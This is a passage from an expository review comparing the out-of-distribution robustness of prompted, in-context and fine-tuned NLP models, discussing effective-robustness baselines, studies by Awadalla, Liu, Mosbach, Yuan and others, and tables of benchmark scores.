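GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B were more robust than the other few-shot prompt fine-tuned models. They were the only ones with more than a billion parameters, so size may matter for prompt fine-tuning even though it didn't for span prediction. The two models are also decoder-only and better at zero-shot question answering than smaller models, either of which could explain their robustness instead.

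*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (2023) gives a more direct comparison between prompt fine-tuning and fine-tuning with a new output layer, using RoBERTa Base models fine-tuned each way on varying amounts of data from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. At equal accuracy on ordinary questions, the prompt fine-tuned models were more accurate on adversarially altered questions. Model size and pretraining can't explain the difference, because both were the same. But robustness to adversarial edits is weak evidence about robustness to text from a new source.

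### Equal OOD scores from unequal SQuAD scores

The best in-context model had about the same average OOD score as the best model on SQuAD, even though its SQuAD score was more than 10 points lower. It had high effective robustness because the baseline trend predicts a lower OOD score for a model with a lower SQuAD score.

The invented baseline from the worked example illustrates this. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 93 on the ID test, an in-context model scores 82, and both score 79.5 out of distribution. The baseline predicts 79.5 for the fine-tuned model and 62.4 for the in-context one, so their effective robustness is 0 and about +17. All 17 points come from the in-context model's lower predicted score. It would be no more accurate than the fine-tuned model on unfamiliar text, and less accurate on text like SQuAD's.

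In-context learning would improve OOD accuracy if its ID scores could rise while the models stayed on their own, higher line. Awadalla and colleagues therefore recommend trying to improve the ID performance of in-context learning. Si, Gan and colleagues (2022) report a result of this kind in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*. They gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 eight solved examples and compared it with RoBERTa, fine-tuned on six question-answering datasets that included SQuAD. Both models answered questions from six datasets that RoBERTa had not been trained on.

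| Model | Average F1, six source datasets (ID) | Average F1, six target datasets (OOD) | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.6 | 62.1 | 19.5 |
| GPT-3, in-context learning | 79.8 | 77.2 | 2.6 |

GPT-3 was about 2 points worse than RoBERTa in distribution and 15 points better out of distribution. With in-distribution scores this close, the result hardly depends on the shape of a baseline trend. It also doesn't depend on using SQuAD as the only in-distribution dataset. However, GPT-3 was far larger than RoBERTa and had different pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of in-context learning.

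Si and colleagues also replaced the source examples in the prompt with examples from each target dataset, and GPT-3's average was again 77.2. They suggest that the examples mainly specify the task and convey little about where the text comes from. This would help explain why putting SQuAD examples in the prompt doesn't specialise a model much to SQuAD. Their explanation may not hold for other tasks and models, since Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, say that in-context learning often generalises poorly beyond the distribution of its examples.

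A more recent experiment with artificial languages gave a result closer to the survey's. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* found that fine-tuning was better than in-context learning on the examples' own language, but that the two were almost equal on increasingly different languages. In-context learning's performance again dropped less under the shift, but it did no better on unfamiliar data.

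### Three test sets that differ from the average

Awadalla and colleagues found much the same pattern on most individual test sets as in the average. One exception was New-Wiki, where all the models scored nearly the same as on SQuAD, whatever the adaptation method. As Miller and colleagues had found with the leaderboard models, new Wikipedia articles lower scores very little, so a more robust model has almost no loss to avoid. New-Wiki therefore lowers any estimate of effective robustness that averages over all 15 sets.

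On SearchQA, the trend for fine-tuned models was flatter than usual, so a gain on SQuAD brought a smaller gain on SearchQA. Most zero-shot and in-context models had no advantage over fine-tuned models, and many did worse than the trend. Only the largest prompted models, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT, still outperformed the rest. Few-shot prompt fine-tuned models kept their advantage over other few-shot and fine-tuned models.

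The largest models may have done well on SearchQA partly because they could answer some of its questions without the passage. The questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and large language models can answer many trivia questions unaided. When Si and colleagues gave GPT-3 questions from TriviaQA without a passage, 73.8 percent of its answers matched the reference exactly. The figure was 40.5 percent for questions from Google searches and 29.8 percent for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts.

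GPT-3's scores when given passages follow a similar pattern. It scored lower than a model fine-tuned on several datasets on SQuAD (87.8 against 91.8 F1) and NewsQA (60.1 against 72.3). But it scored higher on TriviaQA (88.6 against 80.1) and SearchQA (87.3 against 84.7), even though the fine-tuned model had trained on both. Some of a large model's apparent robustness on trivia datasets may therefore come from knowledge gained in pretraining rather than from skill at reading unfamiliar text. This evidence is about GPT-3, so it only suggests an explanation for GPT-J and OPT.

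On DROP, whose questions require reasoning about quantities, performance improved little as SQuAD F1 rose to about 70, then improved rapidly. This change in slope can't be due to answers that span-prediction models are unable to give, because Fisch and colleagues kept only questions whose answers appear in the passage. Awadalla and colleagues compare it to the sudden improvements that other researchers have reported in language models as their size increases.

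Taori and colleagues found a similar bend on ImageNet-A, a set of images chosen because a ResNet-50 network misclassified them. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 scored barely above chance on these images, but accuracy rose quickly among stronger networks. The researchers fitted a separate line to each side of the bend.

If the relationship between SQuAD and DROP scores bends, using a single straight line as the baseline can distort estimates of effective robustness. A line fitted to strong models, where the slope is steep, would predict very low DROP scores for models below 70 F1 on SQuAD. Ordinary weak models and many prompted models with low SQuAD scores would then seem robust.

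### Is prompting the cause?

The survey's best evidence that the adaptation method itself affects robustness comes from the few-shot GPT models, which became less robust as they trained on more SQuAD examples, while each model's size and pretraining data stayed the same. The larger difference between prompted models and fully fine-tuned ones is harder to interpret, because nobody assigned models to methods at random. The effect may also depend on the task, since Liu and colleagues found that zero-shot models were no more robust than prompt fine-tuned ones in sentiment analysis and textual entailment.

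Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, criticised the survey and similar studies for comparing in-context learning in large models with fine-tuning in much smaller ones. They noted that the survey's fine-tuned models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. If robustness improves with size above that level, the survey overstates the benefit of in-context learning.

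To test this, they used seven OPT models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters, and adapted each one by both methods with the same number of examples. One of their ID datasets was RTE, a small textual entailment set. The OOD test was HANS, a set designed to catch models that assume one sentence follows from another because the two share the same words. With 16 examples from RTE, the average differences on HANS depended greatly on which sizes they compared:

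| In-context model | Fine-tuned model | Method with higher HANS accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 350 million parameters | In-context learning | 9 |
| 30 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters | In-context learning | 2 |
| 13 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters | Fine-tuning | 11 |

In-context learning has a clear lead when the models compared differ in size, but the lead mostly disappears when they are the same size. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that in-context learning and fine-tuning generalise similarly and that fine-tuning often does better. However, many of their smaller in-context models scored close to what always giving the same answer would achieve, which made them a weak baseline for fine-tuning. Their test sets also target particular shortcuts, and they compare accuracy directly instead of measuring distance from a trend.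 Their results make model size a serious alternative explanation for the survey's findings, but don't show that it is the right one for question answering.

The survey covered models pretrained on different corpora and didn't separate the effect of the corpus from that of the method. If the prompted models had seen more text like the Reddit posts, web pages and trivia in the OOD sets, the comparison would favour prompting. The bias could run the other way for a model pretrained mostly on text like SQuAD's, so its overall direction is uncertain.

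F1 penalises extra words, and a zero-shot prompt contains no examples of how short an answer should be. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5's F1 on SQuAD was about 55 with zero-shot prompting and about 80 with a few examples in the prompt, while exact matches rose from about 28% to 62%. Some of that improvement probably comes from the form of the answers.

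A penalty of this kind can create effective robustness even when it affects ID and OOD answers equally. Suppose a model on the invented baseline, with an ID score of 90 and an OOD score of 74, starts giving wordier answers that are right just as often. If each score falls to 60 percent of its former value, the model now scores 54 ID and 44.4 OOD. The baseline predicts an OOD score of only 36.3 for an ID score of 54, so the model appears to have gained about 8 points of effective robustness from longer answers.

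This could inflate the survey's zero-shot results. It should matter less for in-context learning, where the examples show the model what a SQuAD answer looks like. Models using in-context learning were also above the trend.

Fully fine-tuned models had the highest in-distribution scores on SQuAD, and most prompted models scored much lower, so estimating a prompted model's effective robustness means extending the baseline to scores where it has few models. A bend in the true trend like the one on DROP would make prompted models seem more robust than they are, and a bend in the other direction would make them seem less robust.

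The few-shot models with a span-prediction layer have lower SQuAD scores than the fully fine-tuned models but follow a similar trend on average. This is partial evidence that the baseline stays close to a straight line overall. The GPT-3 comparison also supports an advantage for large prompted models, and it doesn't require extrapolating the baseline.

The survey used SQuAD as its only ID dataset. Training on SQuAD can teach a model patterns that are useful mainly on SQuAD, such as where its annotators tend to start and end an answer. Those patterns raise a fine-tuned model's ID score more than its OOD score, so a model not trained on SQuAD will look robust by comparison. Shi and colleagues' objection to using a single ID test set for models with different training data also applies to the zero-shot models.

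Awadalla and colleagues note that a training set drawn mainly from Wikipedia may be a poor choice for a model that has to work on many kinds of text. If so, their use of SQuAD would make fine-tuning look less robust than it would with broader training data. They didn't test other training sets, so the size of this bias is unknown.

For in-context learning, Awadalla and colleagues cut the passage in each example to 100 tokens and the passage for the test question to 200. This probably makes in-context learning look less robust than it is. The average passage in SQuAD, the in-distribution dataset, has 137 tokens, so the 200-token limit would seldom remove much. Nine of the 15 out-of-distribution datasets have average passages longer than 200 tokens, and on SearchQA and TriviaQA the limit would remove almost three quarters of an average passage. If the cut removes the answer, the model can only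 recall it from memory or guess.

Shorter passages could also help, since they contain less irrelevant text. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant text to passages, while keeping the evidence for the answer, greatly reduced accuracy on questions that required combining several facts but had little effect when the answer was a single span. Shortening therefore probably helps little on most of the survey's test sets, though HotpotQA is a likely exception. The answers lost through shortening probably matter more, and may partly explain why most in-context models had no advantage on SearchQA. They are unlikely to explain it fully, because Awadalla and colleagues describe shortening passages only for in-context learning, and most zero-shot models had no advantage on SearchQA either.

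## What experiments that vary one factor at a time found

The 350-model survey couldn't separate the effect of prompting from the effects of model size and pretraining data. Liu and colleagues ran controlled experiments, each comparing pretrained models that differed in only one respect: the use of a prompt, the size of the model or the amount of pretraining text. None of the three raised average robustness in every task and setting.

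They chose these factors because each one improves sample efficiency, so a model needs fewer labelled ID examples to reach a given ID score. Sample efficiency could plausibly also help out of distribution, because a model that trains on fewer ID examples has less opportunity to learn patterns that hold only in that dataset. For example, in SNLI, a textual entailment dataset, the word "cat" tends to appear with the label "contradiction", and a model can't learn to rely on that pattern if none of its training examples contain "cat".

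### Comparing models at equal ID scores

When two models have the same ID score, the one with the higher OOD score is more robust. But it is hard to train two different models to the same ID score. Liu and colleagues therefore trained each model on subsamples of many sizes and interpolated between the results to estimate its OOD score at every ID score in between.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model scores 70 ID and 55 OOD after training on 1,000 examples, and 80 ID and 65 OOD after training on 10,000. A large model scores 75 ID and 63 OOD after training on 500. At 75 ID, halfway between its two results, the small model would score 60 OOD, so the large model is 3 points more robust. The large model is also more sample-efficient, since the small model would need roughly 3,200 examples to reach 75 ID (halfway between 1,000 and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale).

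Unlike a fitted baseline, this method doesn't assume that ID and OOD scores follow a straight line on any particular scale, and it doesn't depend on a choice of reference models. But it only works over the range of ID scores that both models reach, and it takes many training runs. Liu and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each model and subsample size, and kept the version with the best ID score. Without that step, a difference in how well the settings suited each model could have looked like a difference in robustness.

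The experiments used 14 datasets. For entailment, models were trained on SNLI or MultiNLI, which covers ten kinds of written and spoken English, and the OOD tests included MedNLI, a clinical dataset. For sentiment, models were trained on IMDb or SST-2, with Amazon reviews of films and television as a further OOD test. For question answering, models were trained on SQuAD or NaturalQuestions, and the OOD tests included TriviaQA, BioASQ and the four SquadShifts sets.

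| Factor | Textual entailment | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt fine-tuning instead of a new output layer (BERT Base) | Gain below about 1,000 training examples | Gain below about 130 training examples | Not tested |
| Larger model (BERT, five sizes) | Almost no change | Gain | Almost no change |
| More pretraining text (RoBERTa Base, 10 million to 1 billion tokens) | Gain | Gain | No significant change |

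The table gives only the direction of the change in average OOD score at equal ID scores, because Liu and colleagues present their results as curves. Sample efficiency improved in every cell they tested, at least with little training data, but robustness didn't always improve with it. The argument about the word "cat" is therefore at best a partial explanation.

### Prompt fine-tuning helps when examples are scarce

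With few training examples, BERT Base was more robust after prompt fine-tuning than after ordinary fine-tuning with a new output layer. The advantage shrank steadily as the training set grew. By about 1,000 examples for entailment and 130 for sentiment, the two methods gave essentially the same results. Even with little data, the gain didn't appear on every test set. Models trained on MultiNLI and tested on SNLI became more sample-efficient with a prompt but no more robust.

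Awadalla and colleagues had seen a similar decline in question answering, where few-shot GPT models lost effective robustness as they trained on more SQuAD examples. Their result is useful because it covers a task that Liu and colleagues left out of this experiment. Liu and colleagues considered models like BERT, which fill in masked words, unsuited to prompt fine-tuning on question answering.

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* bases its claim of higher effective robustness on adversarial edits, and reports an advantage for prompt fine-tuning even with full training sets. After training on all of BoolQ, RoBERTa Base answered 82.0 percent of ordinary questions correctly with prompt fine-tuning and 80.6 percent with a new output layer. When an attack called TextFooler replaced words with near-synonyms, the scores fell to 42.9 and 28.2 percent. People's accuracy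 also fell, from 85 percent on unaltered examples to 74 percent on altered ones, so some of these edits probably changed the right answer.

The same researchers ran several tests of why the prompt helps, and these bear on the survey's suggestion that an untrained output layer is the problem:

- RoBERTa's standard classifier adds two layers with random starting weights. Removing one of them raised accuracy under TextFooler from 28.2 to 37.4 percent.
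- When they started from a RoBERTa network with no pretraining at all, the advantage of the prompt disappeared (11.7 percent with it, 14.8 without).
- Replacing the answer words in the prompt with the names "jack" and "john" hardly mattered. Accuracy under attack was 42.1 percent.

The meaning of the answer words therefore contributes little after full fine-tuning. The benefit seems to come from having the model continue the task it learned in pretraining, with few new weights.

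In a smaller test with natural shifts, the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 1,000 examples from each of five sentiment datasets, using either prompt fine-tuning or a new output layer, and tested every model on all five. When the training and test data came from different datasets, accuracy averaged 89.2 percent with prompt fine-tuning and 86.7 percent with a new output layer. The average ID scores were almost equal, at 91.6 and 91.3 percent, so the 2.5-point gap is close to a direct measurement of the difference in effective robustness.

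That is hard to reconcile with the limit of about 130 examples that Liu and colleagues found for sentiment. One possible reason is that they used BERT, whose standard classifier adds only one new layer, while RoBERTa's adds two. If the random starting weights in these layers cause the damage, ordinary fine-tuning should be at less of a disadvantage on BERT. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Some of the 20 shifts are also very mild. For example, SST-2's sentences come from the Rotten Tomatoes website, and models trained on the Rotten Tomatoes dataset scored about 92 percent on SST-2, compared with 87 percent on their own test set.

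### Larger models gained only in sentiment analysis

The five BERT models ranged from BERT Tiny, with 2 layers, to BERT Large, with 24. Larger models needed fewer training examples in all three tasks, but at equal ID scores their average OOD scores were higher only in sentiment analysis. In that task, BERT Large improved on BERT Base only once the models reached about 92 percent on IMDb. Liu and colleagues suspect that BERT Large was unstable below that point, because those versions had trained on fewer than 1,000 examples.

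The question-answering result agrees with the survey's, which also came from models far smaller than the ones people usually prompt.

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 20 models of different sizes and architectures and concluded that scaling alone doesn't make models adequately robust. The evidence comes mainly from behavioural tests of particular skills and from contrast sets, in which small edits to an example change its correct answer. This conclusion is about absolute performance, because a model could fail such tests and still score higher than its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

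Contrary to the usual pattern for sentiment, larger models had lower effective robustness when trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb reviews. SST-2 examples are single sentences, while IMDb reviews are paragraphs. By one count, the average IMDb test example is about 12 times as long as the average example in SST, the dataset SST-2 was derived from. Liu and colleagues argue that models trained on single sentences struggle with texts this long, and that increasing model size doesn't help.

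Larger models scored higher on SST-2 but not on IMDb (Liu and colleagues call their IMDb accuracy "lower" in one place and "unchanged" in another), so their IMDb accuracy fell further below what their ID scores would predict. The slightly larger drop that Hendrycks and colleagues had found for BERT Large on this pair may have been the same effect. Review length is a plausible explanation, but Liu and colleagues didn't test it separately, for example by shortening the reviews.

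### More pretraining text helped in two tasks out of three

Liu and colleagues varied the amount of pretraining text, but not the kind, by using versions of RoBERTa Base pretrained on 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. The versions pretrained on more text were more robust on average in entailment and sentiment tasks. This is better evidence than the earlier comparison between BERT and RoBERTa, because those two models differ in more than the amount of text.

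In question answering, average robustness did not change significantly, although sample efficiency improved. There was at least one exception. Among models trained on SQuAD that had equal SQuAD scores, those with more pretraining did better on BioASQ, whose questions are about medical articles. Perhaps a model needs a lot of text to see enough medical vocabulary, but this is a guess.

Even the largest of the three versions was trained on only about a third as much text as BERT. The results therefore cover relatively small amounts of text, where each tenfold increase may matter more than it does at larger amounts. Question answering may also begin to benefit only with more text than was tested.

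### Word-overlap shortcuts

HANS, introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), tests whether a model relies on a shortcut, predicting entailment whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. For example, "The managers near the scientist resigned" contains all the words of "The scientist resigned" but doesn't entail it. In MultiNLI and SNLI, most pairs with this much overlap are labeled "entailment", so a model can score well there by relying on overlap. The shortcut gives the right label for only half the pairs in HANS, so a model that relies on it completely scores 50 percent.

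Liu and colleagues also tested the models on HANS, counting both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "not entailment". Accuracy stayed low across model sizes, amounts of pretraining text and adaptation methods, ranging from about 50 percent to little more than 70 percent, even though the best models scored above 80 percent on MultiNLI. The models trained on SNLI stayed below about 65 percent on HANS.

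Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, give exact figures for RoBERTa Large. They fine-tuned it on 512 MultiNLI examples per label, repeated this with five random samples and report the median accuracy:

| RoBERTa Large | MultiNLI accuracy (ID) | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 51.1 | 62.6 |
| Prompt fine-tuning | 84.3 | 54.8 |
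| Prompt fine-tuning with a penalty for changing the weights | 82.7 | 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning with a new output layer | 81.4 | 52.6 |

Training raised the ID score by more than 30 points and lowered the OOD score, on HANS, by about 8. This drop differs from merely failing to rise above a trend. The zero-shot model scored higher on HANS than on MultiNLI, but that means little because guessing gives 50 percent on HANS and about 33 percent on MultiNLI, which has three labels.

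The effect was strongest on one part of HANS, where the second sentence rearranges words from the first. The fine-tuned models labelled nearly every pair in this part "entailment", so their accuracy was almost 100 percent on the pairs where that label was correct and less than 10 percent on the rest. The effect seems to come from the number of training examples rather than training steps, because training for more or fewer passes over the same data gave similar results. Utama and colleagues found the same decline on two other tests of word overlap. On PAWS, which asks whether two questions are duplicates, F1 fell from 51.8 to 29.6.

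The penalty in the third row keeps the weights near their pretrained values. The quantity that training minimises becomes

loss = α · L + (1 − α) · (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

where L is the ordinary training error, θᵢ is a weight of the model, θᵢ\* is the value of that weight before fine-tuning, and α and λ set the strength of the penalty. It recovered most of the loss on HANS at a cost of 1.6 points on MultiNLI. Freezing the lower 18 of the model's 24 layers recovered slightly more on HANS, 61.6 percent, but MultiNLI accuracy was only 76.5 percent, and on a third test of word overlap the frozen model did worse than the ordinary one. This is in line with the survey, where freezing most of a model's weights brought no consistent benefit.

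A model can also learn from its training data to avoid the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues added examples like those in HANS to MultiNLI, and models trained on the result did better on HANS, though they may partly have memorised the templates used to generate the sentences. The architectures can therefore handle such pairs, but ordinary entailment data provide very little training signal for doing so.

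### A benchmark on which the line bends

The experiments described so far used test sets that were already popular. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that many of these are too similar to the training data to test robustness properly. They cite SST and IMDb, which both consist of film reviews. The pair scored 84.6 on a measure that compares the average meaning of the texts in two datasets, where 100 means the averages are identical. This was one of the highest scores among the sentiment datasets in the paper.

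They built a benchmark, BOSS, with one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks. Each ID dataset had to be large and varied. For the OOD sets, they took at most one from each source of text, preferring sets with a different average meaning and then those on which a model trained on the ID data did worst. In sentiment analysis, a T5 model trained on Amazon reviews scored 90.9 percent on held-out Amazon reviews and 92.7 percent on IMDb, so they rejected IMDb. They kept three sets on which the model scored lower, which were tweets (49.9 percent), sentences partly written to fool models (47.4 percent) and SST (75.2 percent).

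Yuan and colleagues then varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of weights they trained, and plotted OOD scores against ID scores. They found three main patterns:

- **A straight line** described sentiment analysis, the recognition of names in text and most of the tests for toxic language. OOD scores rose more slowly than ID scores, so the accuracy gap grew as models improved.
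- **A line with a bend** described question answering. OOD scores rose slowly at first and much faster after a turning point.
- **A V shape** appeared mainly in entailment, where OOD accuracy first fell as ID accuracy rose and then recovered.

One pair of datasets fitted none of these patterns, because models with higher ID accuracy did steadily worse on comments that an automatic attack had altered to evade detection.

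The growing gap in the first pattern contrasts with results on the Reddit and Amazon test sets for SQuAD, where better models had smaller gaps. The bend in question answering resembles the one in the survey's DROP results. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models first learn shortcuts, which help only on the ID data, and learn the task itself later. For entailment, they propose that medium-strength models rely on word overlap the most and that stronger models no longer do. This fits the decline on HANS, but they didn't measure what the models had learned at each stage.

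The V shape needs some caution because, in the example that Yuan and colleagues highlight, all of it lies close to chance. Accuracy on ANLI, an adversarially collected entailment set, moved only between about 28 and 38 percent, and guessing among three labels gives about 33 percent.

Still, a V shape distorts effective robustness much as the bend on DROP does. If the baseline is a straight line, the weakest and strongest models will lie above it and those in the middle below it, even if all were trained the same way. Interpolating between runs, as Liu and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

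### Why zero-shot prompting did worse than in the survey

The most surprising result that Liu and colleagues report is about zero-shot prompting. In the survey, zero-shot models were well above the trend for fine-tuned models. Here they lay on or below the curve for prompt fine-tuned ones, even though they had seen no ID examples at all. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Awadalla and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
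|---|---|---|
| Task | Question answering | Entailment and sentiment |
| Prompted models | Several families, up to 175 billion parameters | BERT Base and a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 |
| Reference | Line for fully fine-tuned models, most of them with high SQuAD scores | Curve for BERT Base after prompt fine-tuning on small to large samples |
| Score | F1 | Accuracy over a fixed set of labels |

Size is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Liu and colleagues also tested a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and it was not above the curve for BERT Base, a far smaller model. If size alone made zero-shot models robust, GPT-3 should have been well above that curve.

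The choice of reference explains part of the conflict. Few-shot prompt fine-tuning is more robust than ordinary fine-tuning, so a zero-shot model could lie above the ordinary fine-tuning trend and still fall below the prompt fine-tuned one. But this can't explain all of it, because in the survey zero-shot models were also above the few-shot prompt fine-tuned ones.

The range of ID scores probably matters too. The survey had to extend its baseline downwards to reach the prompted models, whereas Liu and colleagues had prompt fine-tuned models with low ID scores to compare with. Their entailment curves begin at about 40 percent accuracy, close to the 33 percent expected from guessing. A model that guesses scores about the same on every test set with three equally common labels, so methods can't differ much near that point. Fixed labels also remove the penalty for wordy answers, a penalty that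 could have made zero-shot models look robust in the survey.

Training may also teach a model something about entailment that carries over to other datasets. MultiNLI, SNLI and MedNLI use the same three labels, and a zero-shot model has to guess where annotators draw the line between "neutral" and "contradiction". A model trained on one of these datasets has an advantage on the others. This would raise the prompt fine-tuned curve even if the model relied on dataset-specific shortcuts as much as before.

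BOSS covers sentiment and entailment as well as question answering, so it can be used to check whether the task is the main difference. Yuan and colleagues compared small fine-tuned models with several prompted ones, including text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model than the one Liu and colleagues used. The fine-tuned models were trained on the full ID dataset, with a prompt template for every task except name recognition.

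| Task | Fine-tuned: ID | Fine-tuned: average OOD | Zero-shot: ID | Zero-shot: average OOD | In-context: ID | In-context: average OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 | 57.5 | 82.9 | 71.4 | 84.6 | 73.7 |
| Entailment | 89.4 | 45.5 | 69.7 | 46.0 | 71.2 | 53.2 |
| Name recognition | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 38.4 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
| Question answering | 93.1 | 50.8 | 83.7 | 58.0 | 82.3 | 60.6 |

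The prompted columns are for text-davinci-003, and the OOD averages weight the three test sets equally. The table omits toxic language, for which the preprint gives two different sets of scores for the fine-tuned model.

In sentiment analysis, zero-shot prompting was 8 points worse in distribution and 14 points better out of distribution. OOD scores in this task rise with ID scores, so a fine-tuned model with the same ID score as text-davinci-003 would presumably score even lower than 57.5 OOD. The task alone therefore can't explain Liu and colleagues' result. The choice of test sets seems a better explanation. Their sentiment datasets all contain reviews, mostly of films, and fine-tuned models lose little accuracy when moved from one to another. On SST, the BOSS test set closest to theirs, the zero-shot lead was only 2 points, compared with 17 on the tweets.

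Yuan and colleagues' choice of test sets also favours prompting. They selected datasets partly because a fine-tuned T5 model did badly on them, then compared fine-tuned T5 models with prompted models that were not used in the selection. This would tend to make the fine-tuned models look worse even if both kinds were equally robust. Several of the sets also contain examples that people wrote to fool earlier fine-tuned models.

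The averages also hide large differences between test sets. In question answering, the in-context model's whole lead came from SearchQA, where it scored 69.6 and the fine-tuned model scored 37.5. The fine-tuned model was ahead on NewsQA, 63.8 to 54.8, and its average without SearchQA was about a point higher. As in the survey, the large in-context model may have answered some SearchQA questions from memory. In entailment, zero-shot text-davinci-003 was 12 points better on the adversarial ANLI and 11 points worse on WANLI, which Yuan and colleagues say GPT-3 built from difficult patterns in MultiNLI.

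Other prompted models did much worse. LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, scored lower than the fine-tuned model on sentiment both in and out of distribution, even with examples in the prompt. T5-3B, with zero-shot prompting, scored 84.6 percent on Amazon reviews but only 34 to 38 percent on the three OOD sets. Adding examples to the prompt left all four scores exactly the same, so the model was probably giving every review the same answer. If most Amazon reviews are positive, always answering "positive" would produce this gap, which could be mistaken for a severe lack of robustness. A zero-shot model's position relative to a trend can therefore depend on the mix of labels in the ID test set.

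Yuan and colleagues also warn that large models may have seen some of the OOD datasets in pretraining. They say the only distribution shift they can be sure of for such models is a shift in time, to data published after the pretraining text was collected.

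## How the amount and variety of fine-tuning data change effective robustness

A model trained on a few task examples falls between a zero-shot model and a fully fine-tuned one. Researchers can vary the number of examples to measure how effective robustness changes while the model and its pretraining data stay the same.

### More SQuAD examples, less effective robustness

Awadalla and colleagues prompt fine-tuned GPT models on 16 to 1,024 SQuAD examples, doubling the number each time. They used three random samples at each size, because a very small sample can be unusual by chance. With more examples, SQuAD scores rose and average effective robustness on the 15 out-of-distribution test sets fell.

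A model's effective robustness can fall without the model getting worse on unfamiliar text. The invented scores below use the baseline from the worked example near the start.

| Training examples | ID score | OOD score | Predicted OOD score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50 | 45 | 33.4 | +11.6 |
| 128 | 65 | 52 | 45.0 | +7.0 |
| 1,024 | 78 | 60 | 57.7 | +2.3 |

This model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score rises by 15 points, while its effective robustness falls by about 9 points. The version fine-tuned on 1,024 examples is still the better choice for unfamiliar text, but its OOD score is about 9 points lower than it would be if the model had stayed as far above the baseline as it was at the start.

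Awadalla and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning over-specialises a model to its training task, but at least two other things changed along with the number of examples. One was the amount of training. They trained the GPT models for ten passes over the data whatever its size, so a model with 1,024 examples got 64 times as much training as a model with 16. Utama and colleagues' results on word overlap suggest that the examples matter more than the passes, but those results concern a different task.

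Answer length may also contribute, as it may for zero-shot models. A model given only 16 examples may still produce answers that are too long for SQuAD. If further examples shorten its answers, the F1 penalty for extra words disappears, and so does some of the apparent robustness. Scoring the same answers by whether they contain the reference answer would help show how large this effect is.

The stronger results of GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B could come from their size or their architecture, because the few-shot comparison included no encoder-decoder model as large as these two. Awadalla and colleagues suggest testing a T5 model with more than a billion parameters. Size would be the likelier explanation if it matched the two GPT models, and architecture if it performed like the smaller models. The test would not rule out differences in pretraining data as a cause.

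### What happens during fine-tuning in image models

Andreassen and colleagues had seen a similar decline a year earlier in image models. They measured each model after every pass over the same training set, rather than changing the number of examples. Some models were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. Others were pretrained on JFT, a much larger image collection internal to Google, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network from random starting weights.

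The pretrained models' effective robustness rose early in fine-tuning and then declined, while accuracy kept rising both in and out of distribution. Networks without pretraining had no significant effective robustness at any stage. By the end of training, the advantage had disappeared on ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set, but the same fine-tuned model kept some of it on two other test sets, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Testing only on ImageNetV2 would therefore have suggested that pretraining leaves no lasting effective robustness.

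Part of such a decline could be arithmetic, since a model can't be far above a prediction that is already close to 100 percent. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10 predicts 82.6 percent on the new test set for a model with 92 percent ID accuracy, and 94.1 percent for a model with 98 percent, so the largest possible effective robustness shrinks from about 17 points to 6. This can't be the explanation on ImageNet, where the fitted line predicts about 75 percent on ImageNetV2 for a model with 85 percent ID accuracy, and effective robustness could still be as high as about 25 points.

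The robustness seems to be present before fine-tuning starts. Andreassen and colleagues took a model pretrained on JFT and matched its categories to ImageNet's with hand-made rules, so it could classify ImageNet images without further training. Its effective robustness was about the same as zero-shot CLIP's, although its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower. Fine-tuning ordinarily starts with an untrained output layer, which probably explains why effective robustness rises before it falls.

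Andreassen and colleagues also compared which images the models got right. Every standard ImageNet model misclassified the same 4.8 percent of the test images. A model pretrained on JFT, with fine-tuning stopped when its effective robustness peaked, got about 10 percent of these right. These 237 images came from 198 classes, and the researchers found no pattern among them on inspection. At its peak, this model also often succeeded where more accurate models failed, which is rare among standard models. By the end of fine-tuning, its successes and failures were much like those of standard models. The researchers suggest that varied pretraining changes which images are difficult for a model, and their results fit the idea that fine-tuning gradually removes this difference.

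### How much of this carries over to text

For both images and text, a pretrained model starts above the trend, and fine-tuning it on one narrow dataset moves it towards the trend while its scores improve. Two details from the image models also help explain puzzling question-answering results.

Model size may explain why GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo 1.3B had an advantage after a few hundred examples. Larger image models reached higher peaks in effective robustness, but size had no strong relation to effective robustness in fully fine-tuned language models. Size may matter mainly partway through fine-tuning, in which case a comparison of fully fine-tuned models would miss its effect. This is only a guess, because the image results don't show whether the two GPT models' advantage comes from their size or their architecture.

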